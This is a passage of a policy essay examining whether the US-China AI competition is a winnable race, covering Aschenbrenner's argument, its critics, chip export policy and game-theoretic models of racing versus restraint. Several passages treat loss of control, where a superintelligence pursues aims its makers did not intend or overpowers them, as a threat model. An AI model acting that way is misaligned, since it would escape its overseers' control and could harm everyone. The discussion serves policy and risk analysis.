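# The US-China AI race as a choice between dominance and defeat

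## The argument that the democracies must win or China will

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and many American officials, executives and writers describe the two countries as rivals in a race. The strong form of this claim, the forced-choice framing, is that either the democracies or China must win. Its proponents conclude that the United States has to race, and some add that it must not slow down even for safety.

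The argument relies on five terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence (sometimes ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that could follow once AI does the work of improving AI, since each generation would help build a better one. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to overpower a rival, including its nuclear deterrent. Loss of control means that advanced AI pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it.

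### Who makes the claim

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the recommendation as one sign that the race narrative has taken hold in the United States. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". In September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, President Trump responded, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The following week he said the country would keep racing to become the undisputed leader (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects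 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

Amodei holds a more guarded version of this argument. In a 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI and share the benefits with countries that support it. His company, Anthropic, took up the theme in *2028* (2026), which describes one possible world where the democracies hold a commanding lead and set the rules for AI, and another where China's labs have caught up and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Anthropic thinks tighter export controls on chips, combined with action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

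By the fall, Amodei was also proposing to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei wants safety talks with China and export controls at the same time. According to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), his position is that the United States can slow down only to the extent that China does not catch up. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Beijing called his warnings about Chinese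 AI "fearmongering". Trump and Amodei both say that China must not get ahead but disagree about whether to slow down, so the fear of a Chinese victory does not by itself settle how fast to go.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, gave the fullest statement of the argument before any of these appeared, in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" gives reasons for what is otherwise a slogan. Some of the forecasts in the series have held up well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile that includes among these the prediction that Chinese spies would target AI companies. Aschenbrenner has since grown bolder about timing. In a November 2026 letter to investors, he expects "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence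 in 2028’*). His reason is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so 2027 alone may bring roughly three years' worth of progress, according to a Chinese account of the letter (晓静, 2026, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*). If he is right, the situation the 2024 chapter describes is about two years away.

### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner argues first that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times as many troops against a dug-in army. The American-led coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to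 a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that could see farther at night.

A lead in AI would be only months or a few years, but an intelligence explosion would turn it into a much longer lead in military technology. Billions of automated scientists, working day and night, would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Each year of lead in AI would then equal more than ten years in weapons, and two or three years would be enough to reproduce the military gap of 1991. Automated factories would also produce weapons in huge numbers, including billions of drones.

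Unlike Iraq, however, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner needs an argument beyond the Gulf War. He supposes that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that swarms of tiny drones could secretly sabotage an arsenal, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, he thinks a lead of months could be decisive, because months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow all this down. But he replies that a decisive advantage does not require anything godlike, and the Gulf War does support that point.

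The second premise is that China can compete. Writing in 2024, Aschenbrenner granted that Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American labs. But he saw a clear path for China to outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms once the Chinese Communist Party grasped what AGI meant. China could already make 7-nanometer chips, which he considered good enough even if they were two or three times worse for the money than Nvidia's. He expected electricity to be scarcer than chips, because the largest computing clusters would need 100 gigawatts, and China had in a decade built roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He thought the West's lead in algorithms might come to equal the advantage of a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but that lax security would let China steal it. The essential recipe, he wrote, could be explained in an hour's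 phone call. Worse, in his view, China could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and start its own intelligence explosion with less caution.

Anthropic's account of China's strength is close to the reverse of Aschenbrenner's. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and it concludes that a shortage of chips is holding Chinese labs back. In its view, they stay close to American labs through talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. Both accounts support guarding American technology. But if Anthropic is right about the chips, China's ability to "outbuild" the United States is a much weaker part of Aschenbrenner's case than it looked in 2024, and the case now depends mostly on China's ability to "steal" American technology.

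The third premise explains why losing would be worse than losing an ordinary contest between great powers. Past dictatorships depended on people, who could desert, plot or rebel. A ruler with superintelligence could hand policing to obedient robots and have loyal AIs examine every citizen for dissent, with lie detection that rarely failed. Aschenbrenner infers that such rule could become permanent. Anthropic makes a milder version of this point, observing that the need for human enforcers has limited repression until now. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are and therefore wants to preserve systems that can correct their mistakes, so his argument does not rest on the superiority of American values. He also says that *anyone* with superintelligence would find it hard to resist the temptation to crush opposition, which makes an American victory much less reassuring than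 the chapter's title suggests.

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty, in which both sides would agree not to race, "fanciful". He argues that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could put it behind permanently. Each side would then be tempted to attempt a breakout, a sudden or secret dash for the lead despite the agreement, and would know that the other was tempted too.

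A footnote gives the theory behind this. The arms control of the 1980s cut nuclear arsenals substantially but left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of weapons each. If one side had cheated with a crash program, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating gained little and the agreement was stable. Disarmament to very low levels is different. Where nobody has a bomb, the first few bombs are worth a great deal. Rapid technical change has a similar effect, since a small head start can grow into a large one before the others respond, and Aschenbrenner points to the naval limits and other disarmament after the First World War as cases in which agreements made things less stable. AI, he thinks, belongs with these. What decides the matter on his account is how much a cheat would gain by a short lead, and so the case against treaties borrows its force from the first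 premise: the less a few months are worth, the weaker it becomes. (Whether inspectors could catch a breakout in time is a further question, and critics have replies to it.)

### What the lead is for

Aschenbrenner thinks that a close race would be ruinous, so he is not calling for maximum speed. He expects the intelligence explosion to raise unsolved technical problems, above all how to trust and control systems much smarter than their makers. Solving them might require pausing for, say, six months at a critical moment, or diverting much of the available computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe.

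A large lead would make the delay possible even if the rival did not slow down. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead. A country two months ahead would finish the same pause four months behind, and for fear of this it would probably not pause at all. Aschenbrenner expects that in a close race both sides would rush through the intelligence explosion while new weapons repeatedly upset deterrence, and that each would have reason to attack the other's computing clusters before it was too late. He writes that even a narrow American win would likely be a pyrrhic victory.

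With a lead of about two years, he would use part of it for safety. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, those countries would accept safety norms and a ban on the spread of dangerous capabilities. His precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which offered help with civilian nuclear power and had American military strength behind it.

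Aschenbrenner's position is subtler than the slogan because it ends in a negotiated settlement. He rejects an agreement between near-equals, since each could still hope to win by cheating. But it is doubtful that China would wait for the offer. Aschenbrenner says the deal should forestall last-ditch military sabotage, yet it would come only after the democracies' lead had become plain, and China would presumably have a motive for sabotage before then.

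### Outcomes and policies

The slogan's argument has roughly this form:

1. Either the democracies win the race to superintelligence or China wins it.
2. A Chinese victory would be intolerable.
3. So the democracies must win.
4. So the United States must race.

Line 3 follows from the earlier lines, because if there are only two options and one is unacceptable, only the other remains. The argument is a false dilemma if other options exist, and the fault is then in line 1. The argument's form alone cannot show this. A critic has to identify a third outcome that could actually happen, and a defender can reply that the proposed alternative is a fantasy, as Aschenbrenner does with the treaty.

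Still, line 1 as it stands is false by Aschenbrenner's own account. There are at least four possible outcomes: the democracies win, China wins, both lose, or neither comes to dominate. Both would lose in a devastating war or if they lost control of superintelligence, and Aschenbrenner warns of self-destruction and of superintelligence going awry. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligence that escaped control might itself become dominant. On the fourth outcome, Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. Aschenbrenner can defend a more modest claim, that a wide democratic lead is the only *acceptable* outcome with a decent chance of happening. This is a serious claim, but it is a judgment about probabilities and allows for more than two outcomes.

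The step from line 3 to line 4 has a different defect, because it treats choosing to race as choosing to win. Governments can race, restrain themselves or seek an agreement, but none of these policies guarantees a particular outcome. A country that races may win, but it may also lose or help cause a disaster for everyone. As Rendall and colleagues note, at most one party can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. Restraint leads to defeat only if the other side presses on and the lost time proves decisive. Line 4 therefore needs a further premise, that racing improves the chance of a tolerable outcome more than the alternatives do. For Aschenbrenner, this depends on whether racing would produce the two-year lead he hopes for or the two-month lead he dreads, which depends partly on how China responds.

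The strongest version of the forced-choice framing rests on several premises. A short lead in superintelligence must be decisive even against a nuclear power. China must be racing for superintelligence, or be about to, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is yet determined to do so. A dictatorship that won must be able to make its rule permanent, and the temptation to break out must be strong enough to destroy any agreement between near-equals. The United States must be able to open up a wide lead and be willing to use it to proceed cautiously. Aschenbrenner argues at length for nearly all of this. However, he mostly assumes that the United States would be willing to use its lead this way, and his whole plan for safety depends on that.

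## Whether the United States and China are in a race that can be won

The United States and China are in a race to superintelligence only if China is trying to build it and building it first brings an advantage that the loser cannot undo. The best-known criticism of talk of an AI race predates this dispute and concerns only the use of AI by armed forces.

### Military AI and the definition of an arms race

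In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, denies that there is an AI arms race. His first reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and not a weapon. He grants that countries may well be racing to adopt it, and he thinks early adopters could gain more from improvements in productivity and health care than from military uses.

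His second reason depends on a 1979 definition by the political scientist Michael Wallace, who described an arms race as abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more countries, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic causes. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defense policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25. Scharre allows that the United States and China may meet the other conditions, but argues that their spending does not fit the definition. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. Private companies spend far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

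This argument has a gap because Wallace's test concerns growth, while Scharre's figure is a share, and a small item can grow very fast. Yi-Ling Liu's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is growth of about 31 percent a year. But Wallace meant total military spending, and an extra $1 billion barely changes a budget of $700 billion, so Scharre's conclusion holds, at least for those years.

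Scharre thinks the two countries are in a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, and they respond. One danger is that each side might automate to keep up with the other, until battles moved faster than political leaders could follow. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if its rivals let machines decide and the machines were faster, even if they decided badly. High-speed trading causes a similar problem on stock exchanges, where a regulator can impose "circuit breakers" that halt the market, but nobody has that authority over states.

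The other danger is that armed forces that believe they are in a race may field systems before testing them. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft that crashed four times in development, killing 30 American service members. The program was under schedule pressure and had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. It skipped those tests without a rival close behind, and fear of one could lead armed forces to skip more.

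He does not want the United States to stop competing, but he wants governments to spend more on testing their own military AI and to keep people in effective control of combat. He thinks they should encourage rivals to do the same by being open about how they test and by sending costly signals, such as funding safety research. He also wants them to stop declaring an arms race, since such claims encourage other states to take shortcuts. Joint declarations, codes of conduct and talks between academic experts might help too, though he warns that Russia and China may not cooperate in good faith. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has since taken nearly the opposite view. Lawfare quotes him as saying that in military AI "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment between AI and people.

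In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre says AI makes up about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He calls the rivalry an "adoption competition" in which the side whose organizations best absorb the technology will succeed. He thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic and favors circuit breakers for war. His 2026 chapter "The AGI moment" discusses more general AI. Rendall and colleagues cite its point that even brilliant ideas must get through procurement and production before they change anything.

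The 2021 article is about military AI, however, and does not by itself rebut a claim about superintelligence. Aschenbrenner could accept every figure in it, because the race he describes is to build superintelligence in the first place. Private companies pay for most of that work, and Wallace's test leaves out their spending.

### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, concludes in "The most dangerous fiction" (2026), as quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The reasoning is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, as a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts it, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies.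 Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could come true if China believed it and responded.

He then worked with Liu and two other colleagues on "When the chips are down", a 2026 study of how technology companies had used the story. Liu's summary for Transformer traces the argument through newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and lobbying campaigns, alongside the contracts, donations and government posts of the people who made it. American fears date from 2017, when China's State Council announced that China aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

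Companies soon used the same story to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later an advocacy group with funding from Meta made the same case against state AI laws. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used it to argue for even looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Republicans and Democrats agree no regulation may hamper the contest with China.

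This is good evidence about who gains from the story but weaker evidence that the story is false. Whether there is a race depends on what China is doing, and people with an interest in a claim can still be right. Liu allows that some of those who tell the story sincerely believe it. The story has also been used to support opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials and researchers argued for strict controls on chips because they feared that China would reach AGI first. Several of the research groups involved had money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Liu discloses is also Transformer's main funder. Under President Trump, the same fear has been used to justify fewer rules and, as it turned out, more chip sales.

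### What China is trying to build

China's official plans are mostly about putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative, which Liu describes as the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with demographic decline. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will explore ways of developing general AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, found no sign of a large project like the Manhattan Project and reported that most influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials intent on wide domestic use of AI that the state can monitor and steer.

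China's public statements deserve less weight than how the state uses its computing power, which is harder to fake. China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) calls for turning competition into cooperation, and *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told the 2026 World AI Conference that international consensus should guide AI. But a government racing in secret would have every reason to say the same. Liu points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.

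Much of the evidence for a race comes from companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, laid out a path to superintelligence in three phases: general intelligence, autonomous action, and systems that improve themselves (TechNode, *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era*, 2025). Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* adds that Wu expects superintelligence to create "super scientists" and "super engineers", an idea close to Aschenbrenner's automated researchers. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. According to Fortune (2025), this was more than it had spent on them in the past decade, and Wu has said that Alibaba will spend more.

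Wu was also selling cloud services, and predicted in the same speech that only five or six global cloud platforms would dominate. Alibaba's spending is also modest by American standards. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year. That averages more than $160 billion per company, compared with less than $18 billion a year for Alibaba.

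Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology offers better counter-evidence. It agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but denies that China has played down AGI. The Chinese state backs both adoption and several routes to AGI, including large language models, brain-inspired systems and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Plans that stress adoption therefore do not show that China has no interest in AGI. Still, funding AGI research falls well short of racing to build superintelligence.

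Chinese labs have lately become more open about self-improving AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chinese companies seem to the blogger to take AGI seriously now, but not yet superintelligence. Also in November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could give AI goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Aschenbrenner expected the Party to start racing once it grasped what AGI meant. The *Qiushi* article suggests that at least some people close to the leadership do grasp it and see it partly as a danger, though the article did not call for slowing down and may not reflect policy.

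Some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and a few want AI that improves itself, but the Chinese state does not appear to be racing to superintelligence. The reason is less clear. Critics of the race story usually treat China's restraint as a preference, but Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on scale would make no sense for labs with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that explanation is right, the restraint is partly a result of scarcity and could end once Chinese labs have more chips and capital. It could also end if Beijing came to believe American rhetoric about a race. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the White House plan, whose first line announces a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

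### Chip sales and the American lead

A government that believed superintelligence would decide everything would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it. The Biden administration acted on something like this belief in October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. But in December 2025 Trump approved exports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI processor, to China with a 25 percent fee, as Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* recounts. The following month the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of controls as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently.

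The administration's policy of selling chips to China suits a contest for market share but not a race to AGI. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that the United States wins if the world runs on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. On this view, the two countries are competing for market share. That may be worth winning, but a company or country that loses market share can win it back, and nothing about such a contest justifies treating second place as the end of democracy. Liu reports that the administration is divided on AGI, and its slogans could refer to either contest.

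Chinese models are not far behind American ones. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* put DeepSeek V4 three to six months behind the leading American model in April 2026. That estimate is rough, but the gap had not changed much by the end of the year. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed that it rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, led all models with downloadable weights on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best of these open models are still some months behind the leading American models.

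Such comparisons cover only released models. The leading American labs have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead may be longer. Even so, it is probably well short of the two years Aschenbrenner wanted, and closer to the tight race he thought would be ruinous.

### Whether there is a finish line

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2025) that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. The two countries are on different paths and compete in several areas at once, including the most advanced models, the chips and data centers that run them, the standards other countries adopt, and the use of AI in the physical economy. A country can lead in one area and trail in another. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly contrasts China's approach with the American fixation on AGI. Chan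 told Congress that the competition does not depend only on computing power and AGI, though the United States would hold the decisive advantage if it did.

If AI resembles electricity, the countries that use it most widely will gain more than the one that invents the best version. Scharre gives the industrial revolution as a precedent. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of world manufacturing and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. This supports the view that adoption matters and that no single invention ends the contest. But it only partly supports critics of the race story, because countries that fell behind in a general-purpose technology did end up under foreign rule. They fell behind over a century, though, not the few years Aschenbrenner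 has in mind.

Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could handle its own adoption through automated scientists and factories, so the slow work of reorganizing an economy would no longer hold the leader back. If so, whether a lead could be decisive depends largely on nuclear weapons. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). As Rendall and colleagues summarize his view, even superintelligence would struggle to overcome countermeasures against the sensors and interceptors that Aschenbrenner counts on. The defender has the easier task, because a few surviving warheads are enough to deter, so an attacker must destroy or intercept nearly all of them with no chance to rehearse.

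Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot now conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, and that speculating about it may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against being sure that superintelligence would not disarm a nuclear power, but it applies equally to being sure that it would.

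Two essays from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disagree about how long the winner's monopoly would last. One holds that a monopoly on AGI would be nearly permanent, so deterrence would break down and each side would have reason to launch an unsafe system first. The other expects Chinese labs to follow an American superintelligence closely, and notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That monopoly lasted four years, and Washington did not use it to stop the Soviet program. A short lead in AI would have to grow very quickly to let the leader stop its rival's program.

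There is now some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, as an intelligence explosion would require. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that on well-specified tasks the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research.

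Suppose a Chinese lab reaches every level of capability six months after an American one. If progress doubles in speed, the gap in capability doubles because six months now bring what used to take a year, but the delay is still six months. The delay grows only if AI speeds up the leader's research by more than the follower gains from its own AI and from copying. METR studied one American company and did not measure this. Zhipu and Tencent hope for the same kind of help from their models, and some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But automated researchers need computing power, and a lab that copied a model perfectly could still lack the chips to run enough copies of it. If a lead compounds, it will probably be because the leader has more chips, and in that case the H200 sales give away part of the most important advantage.

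## Whether racing is the rational choice

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts three assumptions, which they grant for the sake of argument, has strong reasons not to race to build superintelligence. The first is Aschenbrenner's claim that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage, which seems to imply that the United States should race. The other two are that governments understand what superintelligence would mean and that they put their own survival first.

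### Dangers for a country that races

One danger is preventive war. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent for good might prefer to fight while it still had one. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it could attack American data centers and chip plants with cyberweapons or conventional weapons and hope that Washington would limit its response. In a war game they cite, the countries that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

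They see three ways to race without running this risk. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no one to race against. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely given how much construction and electricity it would need. Or the rivals might expect to win and see no need to attack, which requires a close race. Good security does not solve the problem either. It would stop China from keeping up by stealing American research, but that would give China more reason to attack.

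Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" would give the United States time to slow down for safety, but a wide lead also gives the country behind its strongest motive to attack. This is a serious difficulty because a narrow lead, which may keep the peace, would leave no one time to be careful.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over research that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a visible intelligence explosion would not look harmless. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. It is reasonable on any view to doubt that an attack would work, but doubts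 about the motive mostly depend on governments not believing in a decisive advantage. A government that did believe in one would have a motive to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also think the premise makes loss of control a greater danger, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. An AI that could overpower any army could also overpower its makers' army. A decisive advantage also requires very fast progress, because rivals could match or interrupt slow progress. Fast progress leaves little time to check whether the methods that controlled one system still work on a far more capable one, and a race tempts governments to shift resources from safety to capabilities. Aschenbrenner accepts most of this but disagrees with them about whether a race would produce a lead long enough to deal with the danger.

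The third danger is to democracy at home. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China. This would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman compare the AI to a soldier who ought to refuse illegal orders. They think that designing an AI to do this would take time and public oversight, and a fast, secret project would allow little of either. They also suspect that no institution could hold so much power in check, which would be a reason not to build superintelligence even at a slower pace.

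Rendall and colleagues apply these points to Aschenbrenner's plan. They argue that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. Aschenbrenner also seems to assume that China would not attack first, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government at an acceptable cost. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the aims its makers intended. A later administration might care more, but Trump will still be president if superintelligence arrives in 2028, as Aschenbrenner now expects.

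### How much trust restraint requires

These dangers give both countries reason to want no race at all. They do not show that either should hold back alone, because a country that holds back while its rival races still faces most of the dangers and may also lose the race.

Defenders of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. Here defecting means racing. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In this game each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and defects only if it expects the other to defect. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

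| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 10 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **The United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

(The paper's own table lists the 2s and 0s in the opposite order. Read in the usual way, it would reward a country for holding back against a racing rival, which contradicts the paper's definition of a trust dilemma.)

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 for restraint and 2 for racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 for restraint and 1 for racing. Its best choice therefore depends on what it expects China to do. If p is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, so p must be above 1/9, or about 11 percent.

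On these numbers, the United States should hold back even if it thinks China will probably race. Katzke and Futerman therefore say that verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

The numbers are only an illustration, however, and the result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the United States would have to think China at least 50 percent likely to hold back for restraint to be rational. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would race even if it were certain that China would not. Contrary to what Katzke and Futerman say, the trust required does not always fall as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, because it also depends on the value of racing alone. Raising that value from 2 to 9 leaves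 the gap at 9 but raises the trust required from 11 to 50 percent.

So they need to show that racing alone would be much worse than mutual restraint. The three dangers are fairly good evidence for this. But a government confident that it could control its AI and survive its rivals' reaction could still prefer to race alone. Its leaders might even regard concentrated power as a benefit, since they would hold it.

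Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government would build superintelligence despite the danger to humanity. Suppose the government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it goes ahead and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back. If it thinks defeat by China would be as bad as loss of control, it will go ahead, because 10 percent is less than 20. But if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, the same government would stop.

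*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how large the risk of catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to hold. If both countries pause, each gets a payoff of 0. If one builds alone, it either wins or causes a catastrophe for everyone. Building alone is then worth less than a mutual pause if the chance of catastrophe is greater than the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from catastrophe. This threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

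This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to China, because China does not win in either of the cases compared. The prospect of a Chinese victory is a reason to race if China is racing, but not to break a pause that China is keeping. The threshold does depend on the value of winning, and it rises to 50 percent if winning is as good as doom is bad. A reader replied to the post that superintelligence might save a leader from aging and death, which could make winning very valuable to that person.

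### A leader and a laggard

These examples treat the two countries as equals, so they cannot test the idea of a healthy lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one country can be ahead. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

In the model, each country chooses once, either to race or to pause, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. Racing is faster, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries, whereas a win by a pausing country is always safe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, though the exact figure is a matter of judgment. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes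 as bad as extinction.

The model has four other quantities:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, which is 0 when the countries are level.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0, losing safely is as good as winning, and at 1, the winner takes everything.
- σ is uncertainty. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it only makes a lead count for less.
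- C is the cost of lost control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

The higher C is, the more reason a country has to pause. Depending on the numbers, the countries end up in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races, as in a trust dilemma. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races.

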